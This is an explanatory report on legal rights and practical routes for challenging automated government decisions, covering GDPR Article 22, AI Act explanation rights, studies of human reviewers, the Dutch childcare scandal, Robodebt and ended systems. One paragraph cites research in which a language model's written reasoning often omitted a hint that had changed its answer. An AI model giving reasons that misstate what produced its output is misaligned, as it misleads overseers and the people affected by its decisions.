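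Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points out that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers. If a click by an official were enough for a decision to count as human, a ministry could easily avoid the provision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on the case of a person who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, gives two reasons for the ruling. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and if the score did not count as a decision, the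 applicant would lose the right to information about how the agency had produced it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

If Denise lived in the EU, the ruling would probably cover her ministry, since its officials accept 97% of the model's recommendations. But whether it applies depends on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the score. A ministry whose officials overruled the model more often might fall outside the ruling, even if they overruled it in the wrong cases.

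### Getting reasons

A right to information is of little use if the company can send something unintelligible. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court made a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. She had to go to a second court to enforce that ruling, and the second court asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her.

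According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that uses automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

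This is a considerable improvement on a letter saying "your household income is too high", but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can produce the explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes that scholars doubt how well such rights work in practice, because AI models are complex and their workings are hard to put into terms people understand. The reasons a language model writes may also not be what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a ministry would have to test that before using a model's reasons in a letter.

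The AI Act's right to an explanation avoids the argument over "solely". *Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, which would include a refusal that an official had approved. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes that to mean that the GDPR comes first. Article 86 also gives the person only an explanation, so somebody who wants a human to reconsider the decision, or a tribunal to reverse it, has to rely on other law.

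It is unclear when people can start using the Article 86 right against benefit decisions. Before the July 2026 amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers to expect the right from 2 August 2026. The dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* show that the amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a ministry can argue that no benefit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that claimants therefore can't use the right for the first sixteen months. A claimant can reply that the Act already lists benefit systems in an annex and that Article 86 refers to that list. A court may have to decide between these readings.

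The amendment also delayed the duty to tell claimants that a high-risk system was involved until December 2027, although they can arguably ask for an explanation now. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Until then, someone in Denise's position would have to guess that such a system was involved before asking for an explanation.

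BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, proposes that organisations send explanations without waiting for a request. An organisation that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short deadline. BEUC also wants a person who discovers a likely breach through an explanation to be able to complain to the authority that supervises AI products. That makes sense, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the amendment, reported that several member states had yet to appoint such an authority.

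Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It then welcomed an early draft from the member states that appeared to drop the change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations would follow. The current article remains law until those negotiations finish.

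Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if they offer the safeguards in the table. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Housing claims like Denise's would mostly fall under the looser rule.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

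Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how much the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers add detail by regulation. Ministers who run such systems can therefore influence when claimants have rights against them.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

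Denise's official had the authority to reject the recommendation, but he had forty files to decide in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 11 minutes for each. The experienced staff who rechecked refusals needed two hours per file. The official also saw only a score and a recommendation, so he had no particular reason to wonder about the post.

The ministry's own figures suggest that such checking achieves little. If the 1,000 refusals represent the 97% of the model's recommendations that officials accepted, they rejected about 31. Even if all 31 rejections were right, officials caught only about a fifth of the wrong recommendations, because they let another 120 through.

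A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officials are checking an AI system's recommendations, because they should accept nearly all of them if the system is very accurate. The useful figure is the share of wrong recommendations they catch. Airports measure something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. A ministry could add old claims with known errors to its officials' queues, as long as nobody lost money because of a test.

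The reviewer who hears a complaint faces a similar difficulty. A reviewer who opens Denise's file and sees "78, recommend refusal, accepted" knows that the AI recommended refusal and that someone agreed before reading her letter.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from earlier research that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. Worse, he argues, the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the officials overseeing them. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public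 would then review the agency's case.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people rely too much on a machine despite warning signs from elsewhere (automation bias) and whether they follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype (selective adherence). Participants in the Netherlands were given a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and had to make decisions about teachers' contracts.

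In the first study, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert. A second study, with 904 people, produced the same result, but participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found that participants did not favor the algorithm's advice, but it did not find the difference by ethnicity. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had made discrimination front-page news. The researchers suspect that this made them more careful, in which case the effect may fade.

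These results don't contradict Green, because participants may defer equally to algorithms and experts and still defer too much to both.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's research service, came closer to testing oversight itself. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

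Doctors trained in AI still made worse diagnoses when a language model gave them bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the suggestions in three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic score averaged about 73%, against 85% for those who received only sound suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the model. The sample is small, and diagnosing patients differs from deciding housing claims, but the result should worry any ministry that plans to rely on a training course to prevent such errors.

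Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to overrule some scores.

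These results conflict with the doctors' results, plausibly because the AI systems gave the two groups different kinds of output. The staff in Allegheny had a score, which they could check against the caller's account and family records. The doctors also had the facts of each case, but the model gave them a fluent argument for a particular diagnosis, which may be harder to resist than a score alone. Nobody seems to have directly compared the effects of scores and written arguments on decisions about benefit claims.

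Better AI complicates the case for human review. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. By contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues studied an American bail court in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025). They found that showing a judge a risk assessment did not significantly improve the decisions, but replacing the judge with the assessment or a language model would have made them worse. The trial involved only one judge, and today's language models are much stronger than the one it used.

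A ministry may eventually find that its officials make a good system slightly less accurate. That would be a reason to stop asking them to approve every recommendation, but a weak reason to abolish review after a complaint, because a reviewer who telephones Denise and learns about her brother has information the model never had. Reviewers are likely to be most useful if they gather such evidence and reach a provisional view before they see the score.

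### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents had nearly all the formal steps Denise would want. They could object to the tax authority, which paid childcare benefit, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Even so, from about 2005 to 2019 the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families for repayment. It demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

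Much of the damage came from the way officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back. For example, a family with childcare costs of €14,000 and a benefit of €12,000 might have proof of paying the provider only €13,500. The authority would demand all €12,000 back, whereas a proportionate rule would have required the family to repay about €430. The Council of State upheld this reading for years, until October 2019, when it found that the law had always allowed a proportionate approach.

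Officials also made matters worse through actions that did not depend on a computer. They suspected certain childminding agencies of fraud and stopped the benefit of everyone who used them. In 2014, for example, more than 200 parents who used an agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit this way. Officials wrote to parents asking for missing documents without saying which ones. The authority took far longer to handle objections than the law allowed, and it withheld relevant papers from the courts. It also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often on weak evidence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan.

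The risk model played a more limited role. From 2013 the authority scored new claims with a program trained on past ones, and staff checked the claims with the highest scores. One of the program's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

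The model therefore helped determine, unfairly, who came under suspicion, but what happened to them next depended on how officials and judges applied the law. Removing the model would not have saved the Eindhoven parents, since people had singled them out because they suspected the parents' agency. Under a proportionate rule, many of the parents the model selected would have had to repay only a few hundred euros, but the selection would still have been unfair because foreign nationals would have faced more checks.

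Most appeals failed because every level applied the same harsh rule. A parent could get a hearing, a human reviewer and a reasoned judgment, and still lose each time. The few successful appeals did little for other parents. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of a parent from the Eindhoven group. That month Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate the rest of the group. The authority did not follow her advice, and the government began to put things right only after two more years of pressure from journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez.

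### Reasons a claimant can act on

Many of the failures above start with a letter that gives the claimant nothing to dispute. Denise's ministry could follow the CJEU's suggestion and write: "Our system found post for another adult at your address. Without it, we would not have recommended refusal. If this person is not your partner, send us a statement from them." She would know what to send. The ministry could work out whether the address record changed the recommendation by running her claim again without it.

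Some comparisons of this kind aren't useful. "You would have scored below 70 if you had lived in another district" may be true, but she can't act on it, and where she lives isn't a lawful reason to refuse her. The letter also has to give the legal ground. She lost the allowance because the ministry believes she has a partner, and a score of 78 is at most evidence of that. Cheats could also learn from such a letter, though they could probably guess much of what it says from the questions on the form.

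### Payment while the appeal runs

If it takes five months to challenge a decision, a person may be evicted before the challenge is decided. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Under Dutch administrative law, by contrast, an objection does not normally suspend the decision.

Suspending the decision would help the Dutch parents, from whom the state was demanding money. It would not help Denise, who would still have no allowance and would need an interim payment. For the 60 people who appealed in the earlier example, five months at £380 would cost £114,000, half of which would go to people who then lost. But the offer would attract more appeals. If all 1,000 appealed, about £1.7 million would go to the 880 who were not entitled, and £228,000 to the 120 who were. The ministry could recover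 some of the £1.7 million later, but it would then be collecting debts from poor households. Under a narrower rule, it might pay only people who face eviction, or who have sent evidence that answers the reason for refusal, if the ministry gave one.

### Complaining as a group

González Pérez could see a pattern because many of her clients had used the same agency, while a single parent saw only a demand for money. Group complaints let someone who can see the pattern make the argument, and they spread the cost of a lawyer and an expert over many cases.

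Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. The second option matters more here, since people who don't know that a model scored them won't ask for help. The EU's directive on collective actions by consumers now also covers the AI Act, but it deals with traders, so it is more likely to help the Austrian phone customer than someone denied a benefit by a ministry.

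People who challenge decisions as a group may differ in ways that affect their entitlement. Ten people whose relatives collect post at their address have the same complaint about the use of address records, but two of them may also have an undeclared partner. A court can rule on that complaint for all ten and leave the ministry to decide each person's entitlement.

### From one appeal to everyone affected

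Software makes it easier to find other people with the same problem. When Denise wins, the ministry can rerun all 1,000 refusals without the address records and list the people whose scores fall to 70 or below. If there are 100, checking their cases at two hours each takes 200 hours, and none of them has to write a letter. The ministry could not find people this way if officials had each made different mistakes.

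Someone has to start the search, though, because a tribunal usually decides only the case before it, and a ministry can pay the winner and carry on as before. One solution is to record the cause of every successful appeal and require a search once the same cause has appeared, say, three times. The search should cover people who never appealed, and the ministry should tell them why it is writing. The ministry also needs a rule for claimants who turn out to have received too much, because many people would rather not have a review that could leave them in debt.

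From 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions searched its records for people, mainly women, whose state pension it had underpaid. The search took about four years and found more than 100,000 of them, some of whom died before the money arrived. The errors mostly involved old computer systems and manual work rather than AI.

British law can also limit back payments. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, if a senior tribunal or court rules that officials misread the law, other claimants can generally benefit only from the date of that ruling. A claimant who had lost £380 a month for the previous two years would recover none of it. The rule does not cover officials' plain mistakes of fact, which the department can correct from the start of the claim. A lot of money could therefore depend on whether the department was wrong about who lived with Denise, or wrong in law to treat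 her brother's post as evidence of a partner.

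## Can citizens change or end the use of an AI system?

Even if Denise's ministry repaid everyone it had wrongly refused, it could keep using the model that scored them. Citizens who want the model changed or dropped have to persuade or force someone with power over it, such as a minister, a court or a city council, to act.

Governments do give up such systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. Half were already in use when they ended, and only nine ended after a pilot, when stopping is easier. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, and legal action in 19. Many cases had several causes. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) covers 40 campaigns against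 algorithms, including some used by private companies. The use of 24 of these algorithms had ended in at least one place. Neither study shows how likely a new campaign is to succeed, because the researchers could only collect cases that had left a public trace.

### Four systems that ended

The Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to link records on tax, housing, benefits and much else, and to report people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. A law authorised it from January 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) notes that the data protection authority and the Council of State had raised major objections. In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation later joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right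 to private life and had no binding effect. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data. But the government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check its claim that SyRI used a "simple decision tree". The court objected to the law "in its current form", so parliament could still pass a better one.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It relied heavily on averaging their income, which was inaccurate and inconsistent with social security law, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income while he claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so it looks as if he hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights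 when he was claiming, and the department demands money back. As Redden and colleagues point out, people in his position then had to prove that they owed nothing.

In 2020, after England's A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to set the grades, which largely decide university places. Teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, the formula largely ignored the estimates and gave out the school's usual spread of grades in rank order, adjusted for how that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was unlikely to get one. About 39% of grades were below the teachers' estimates. Students protested, and four days later the government gave them the teacher's estimate wherever it was higher.

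In a more recent case, police in Austin, Texas, used cameras that read number plates and alerted officers when a car was on a watch list. The city council cut funding for an earlier version in 2020, then approved a new trial in 2022 despite privacy objections. In June 2025, shortly before the trial was due to end, the city manager withdrew a proposal to renew it after residents and council members objected, partly because they feared that federal immigration officers would get the data.

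| | SyRI | Robodebt | Exam grades | Austin's cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Comparison of records; details secret | Arithmetic | Statistical formula | Machine learning that reads images |
| Start | January 2014 (legal basis) | April 2015 (pilot) | 13 August 2020 (results day) | March 2024 (trial) |
| First public warning | By 2014, from two official advisers | 2016 | July 2020, from a parliamentary committee | 2022, before the council approved the trial |
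| End | February 2020 | November 2019, for debts based only on averaging | 17 August 2020 | June 2025 |
| People affected | Total unknown; five projects from 2015 | More than 500,000 | About 280,000 grades below teachers' estimates | Every driver who passed a camera |
| What forced the end | A court judgment | Lawsuits, and legal advice that averaging was unlawful | Protest | Objections when the permission ran out |
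| What replaced it | Other data-linking projects | Debts based on more evidence than an average | Teachers' estimates, unless the formula's grade was higher | Police work without the cameras |

The comparison is limited in what it can show about AI, because only Austin's cameras clearly used machine learning. Robodebt and the exam formula were simple enough for an outsider to check by hand, and SyRI may have been. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could demonstrate the fault in Robodebt, yet the government kept the scheme going for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. A fault in a learned model, like the one that misread the post at Denise's flat, would probably take longer to find and prove. But once a fault is public, ministers, judges and campaigners have much the same choices whatever the software is.

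The exam formula may have ended so quickly because everyone learned their grades on the same morning, families of all incomes were angry, and the replacement grades were already on file. Robodebt's letters reached people with little money, one at a time, over several years, and dropping the scheme meant giving up expected revenue. We can't tell from four cases how much each difference mattered. However, *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that consumer products ended sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.

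### Which routes are open

| Route | Who can start it | What it can change | Time taken in known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters, on a date set by law or the government | Anything, if the winners act | Years |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Members of parliament | Usually nothing directly; it recommends | Months, plus however long ministers take to respond |
| Litigation | People affected and, in some countries, interest groups | Unlawful uses, and sometimes the law behind them | Nearly two years for SyRI; several in some American cases |
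| Protest or press campaign | Anyone | Whatever officials concede | Four days in England; often years |
| Local ban | City councillors | Use by that city's own departments | Often years of campaigning first |
| Ballot measure | Anyone who can collect enough signatures | A law | Just over two years in California |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually a government or parliament | Usually nothing directly; it advises | Months |
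| Procurement condition | Officials, or the body that approves the contract | The terms, the supplier or the purchase | Before signing, or at renewal |

Elections can change the most, but voters choose between parties on taxes, hospitals and many other issues, so a faulty benefit system rarely decides the result. In May 2019, more than two years after criticism of Robodebt began, Australians re-elected the government that ran it. The party that won the next election, in 2022, had promised the Royal Commission during its campaign, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone more than two years before that election, so the vote led to an explanation of the scheme but did not end it.

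Inquiries can come sooner, but ministers can ignore them. An Australian Senate committee recommended suspending the Robodebt scheme in June 2017, but the government continued it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined why government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner had not stopped it. Several tribunal members had ruled against averaging in individual appeals. The department accepted those rulings instead of challenging them in a higher court, to avoid a precedent that would have bound it in every other case.

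A court can order a government to stop using an AI system, but only if the system breaks a law. A lawsuit also demands more of the people who start it than any other route does. In Idaho, an algorithm cut home care budgets for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their lawyers spent over $40,000 on expert advice and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Few claimants could pay for that, so it matters a great deal whether legal charities exist and whether the law lets them sue. In the SyRI case, organisations could sue before any individual victim had learned of a risk report. Few victims would have learned of one, because the law didn't require the government to tell them.

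Repairing the harm a system has done takes even longer. Under the first Robodebt settlement, in November 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, The Conversation reports. After the Royal Commission, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, and people who chose to have their losses assessed individually can expect payments to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot. Most organisations in *The Fall of an Algorithm* never revisited the decisions their abandoned systems had made.

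Press coverage can work much faster than a lawsuit. For four years, Oregon's human services department used a program to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. It halted the program two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story about a similar tool. Of the 31 systems that governments ended after putting them into use, Redden and colleagues found that 17 had received critical or investigative coverage and 18 had faced a government review or legal challenge. Protest and journalism therefore often seem to work by prompting someone with formal power to act.

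Local bans have mostly been on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned it, usually after years of campaigning. A ban binds only the city's own departments, so state police and federal agencies can still use the technology there. City police may also get around a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

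Ballot measures let voters decide directly, though organising one takes money and the result can be hard to interpret. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments that would help decide who stayed in jail before trial. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 56% of voters rejected the law in November 2020. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the risk scores. Nobody can tell from the result how many people voted against the algorithm and how many voted to keep cash bail. Many counties went on using risk scores after the vote. Voters may also choose more technology, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 when they approved a measure that gave their police more freedom to try out surveillance tools.

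A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. It suits questions like how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, because members have time to think about the trade-off. But a government normally has to convene the assembly and choose its question, and can ignore its recommendations. No assembly appears to have ended a government AI system.

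Procurement is the least visible route and may be the easiest, because a ministry has most bargaining power before it signs. Citizens can influence it only indirectly, for instance by pressing a council to refuse a contract. Questions of procurement or ownership contributed to ending six of the 61 systems that Redden and colleagues found. In Britain, Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that representatives of the technology department sometimes call deals with AI companies "collaborations" and not "procurement". This could make the route harder to use, because without a formal purchase it is less obvious when anyone would insist on a right to inspect the system or leave the arrangement.

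### Systems that came back

A Dutch court struck down the SyRI legislation, but the national steering group behind SyRI's projects could still run projects without it. According to the judgment, the group had coordinated 160 anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014, only 22 of which used SyRI or its forerunners. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that dozens of low-income neighbourhoods had been targeted with very similar profiling. Indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The government also used an algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal to pick out suspicious addresses. The social affairs minister then announced an external review of the group's methods.

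Parliament later passed a new law on sharing data between public bodies. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), the law took effect in March 2025 and covers four partnerships that work on health care and security, organised crime and money laundering. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that opponents included the trade union federation and the benefit recipients' council that had taken part in the SyRI case. The law has different aims from the SyRI legislation and, unlike it, requires that people be notified when the partners exchange their data. The campaigners' victory seems to have improved the rules on linking data without ending the practice.

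PredPol, an American company that sold police forces software to predict where crimes would happen, is a plainer example of rebranding. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica, and public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 another supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of its technology and kept versions of it going, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm*. A city can end its own contract but can't stop the company from selling elsewhere.

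Some systems stay in use because the alternative might be worse. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again, and the estimate affects how much protection a woman gets. Critics found that it had underestimated the danger in some cases. But switching it off would leave officers to judge thousands of cases unaided, and they might not make fewer mistakes. In such a case, campaigners may do better to demand more cautious thresholds and an easy way for officers to raise the estimate.

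### Why ending a system is hard

People lose skills they don't use. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology looked at doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients by colonoscopy. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without AI after they had got used to its help. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Nobody seems to have measured the same effect among benefit officials. However, *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that when American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to scramble to devise a new process and train people to assess needs.

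Suppliers may also resist the end of a contract. In August 2025 Evanston, a city next to Chicago, switched off its number-plate cameras and gave the supplier, Flock Safety, notice that it was ending the contract. A state audit had found that the company had let federal border officers search data from Illinois. Flock disputed the city's right to leave early. The local news site Evanston RoundTable reported that Flock took most of the cameras down and then put them back up. The city demanded their removal and covered them with plastic bags in the meantime. Evanston did get out of the contract, and a city can easily do without street cameras, but a benefits office would have to keep paying claims during a dispute like this.

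Moving records to another supplier can be difficult because an export may contain every claim but leave out how the fields relate to each other, or which version of the model scored which claimant. The new supplier then has to reconstruct this information before it can pay anyone. Most figures on such lock-in come from ordinary computing. In 2025 Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. Some of the others were presumably content to stay, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted to leave but couldn't.

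Britain's Post Office is a more striking example, although its Horizon system is accounting software, not AI. Faults in Horizon made money seem to be missing from local branches, and hundreds of people who ran them were wrongly convicted of theft or false accounting. In December 2019 the High Court found that earlier versions had been unreliable. In 2025 the Post Office was still paying the same supplier, Fujitsu, to run the system, after several attempts to replace it had failed. More than 11,000 branches need it to take payments, so the Post Office couldn't switch it off without a replacement.

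*The Fall of an Algorithm* describes a "domino effect" from dropping a system that other work depends on. A stand-alone chatbot is fairly easy to drop, but dropping software that feeds payments, debt collection and appeals can force changes in all of them. For example, Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud from 2013 using software called MiDAS. The state stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself in 2015. But MiDAS also handled ordinary unemployment claims, and the state did not choose a supplier to replace it until 2022.

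Finally, a government may already have spent the savings it expected. Ministers presented Robodebt as a budget measure, and The Independent reports that they promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. Stopping it would have left a gap in the budget, although the expected savings never existed. Shorten, the minister who received the Royal Commission's findings, quoted its estimate that the scheme had cost A$971 million and left the government about A$565 million worse off overall. Adding the new settlement, with its legal and administrative costs, brings the loss to about A$1.1 billion.

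The money that Denise's ministry saves by using the score makes the system harder to end. The ministry handles 20,000 claims a quarter and needs about eight full-time staff if each official reviews 40 files a day. Without the score, it would need about 86 if each claim took two hours, the time needed for a careful recheck. At £40,000 per person, the difference is £3.1 million a year. The real difference is probably smaller, because many claims are simple and don't need two hours. The finance ministry may have already put the savings towards a hospital. A minister who wanted to end the system would then have to find the money again, which is harder than if it had never been promised.

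No public body seems to have published a full account of what it cost to take a task back from an AI system. The rebuilding cost in the earlier worked example is therefore a guess, and governments signing contracts now also have to guess what rebuilding would cost.

### Ways to keep the choice open

A system with an expiry date ends unless a majority votes to keep it, so critics don't need a majority to stop it. This worked in Austin, where the trial was short and the police had managed without the cameras before. In France, however, politicians have tried twice to postpone such a date. A 2023 law allowed AI to analyse video from security cameras around the Paris Olympics, as an experiment that would end in March 2025. An official evaluation found uneven results, but Parliament voted to extend the experiment. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had been attached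 to an unrelated bill, and the government then put a new extension in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

The French date was still useful because it led to an evaluation and several public debates. It would have been more useful if the law had specified in advance what result would justify renewal. Amsterdam came closer to this with Smart Check, a machine-learning model designed to select welfare applications for investigation. The city spent about €500,000 on the model, worked extensively on its fairness, and tested it on real applications in 2023. The model proved biased in new ways and didn't improve on caseworkers, so the city dropped it, losing little because caseworkers were still doing the job.

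Exit clauses set the terms for ending a contract before it is signed, while the supplier still wants the sale. A useful clause lets the ministry leave on short notice for a stated price, and requires the supplier to return all records in an open format and keep the old system running during the handover. It should also specify who owns a model trained on the ministry's data. The law can provide some of these protections. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers can generally leave a cloud service with at most two months' notice, and providers must help them switch. Since 2025, American federal agencies have had instructions to include protections against lock-in in new AI contracts. Suppliers will charge for flexibility, and a small council may not have the bargaining power to insist on it, but a higher price at the start at least shows voters what the option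 to leave costs.

A manual fallback is more expensive. Denise's ministry could not justify keeping 78 people idle in case it ever wanted to drop the model. It could instead have staff decide a random 5% of claims without seeing the score. This would take 2,000 hours a quarter, or between four and five full-time staff, and cost about £170,000 a year. Those staff would keep their skills and could train others. The ministry could also compare their decisions with the model's, which would be useful even if it never ended the contract. But they could not handle 20,000 claims by themselves, so the ministry would need an emergency rule, such as paying straightforward claims at once and checking them later, and would have to accept some wrong payments.

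A drill tests whether that rule works. The ministry might switch the model off for a week each year, without warning the local offices, and publish how long claimants waited. Ireland's health service faced an unplanned shutdown in May 2021, when a malware attack forced hospitals back to pen and paper. Staff kept urgent care going, but many appointments were cancelled and full recovery took about four months. A planned week would be much less disruptive, and it would reveal practical gaps, such as a form that no longer exists on paper. Some claimants would wait longer during the drill, so the ministry should exempt anyone facing eviction.

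Citizens could also have the right to trigger a review themselves. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures within 100 days force a national vote on most new laws. Swiss voters used this right to change who would run a digital identity system. In 2021 they rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identities, and in 2025 they narrowly accepted a state-run version.

For a housing allowance, though, 50,000 signatures is far too many, because only 1,000 people a quarter are refused after a recommendation from the model, and few other voters would sign on their behalf. A more realistic trigger would be, say, 100 claimants' signatures or a wrongful refusal rate above 10%. A low threshold invites organised complaints, which AI now makes easy to write, so the ministry would need to check that each signatory had received a decision. To limit the cost, the trigger could first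 prompt a recheck of 200 random files, and lead to a public hearing only if the recheck confirmed the problem.

### Can a government bind itself to what citizens decide?

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' assembly on the climate "without filter", but the law did not oblige him to keep his promise. The assembly had 150 members and a budget of over €5 million. Macron rejected a few of its proposals outright, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

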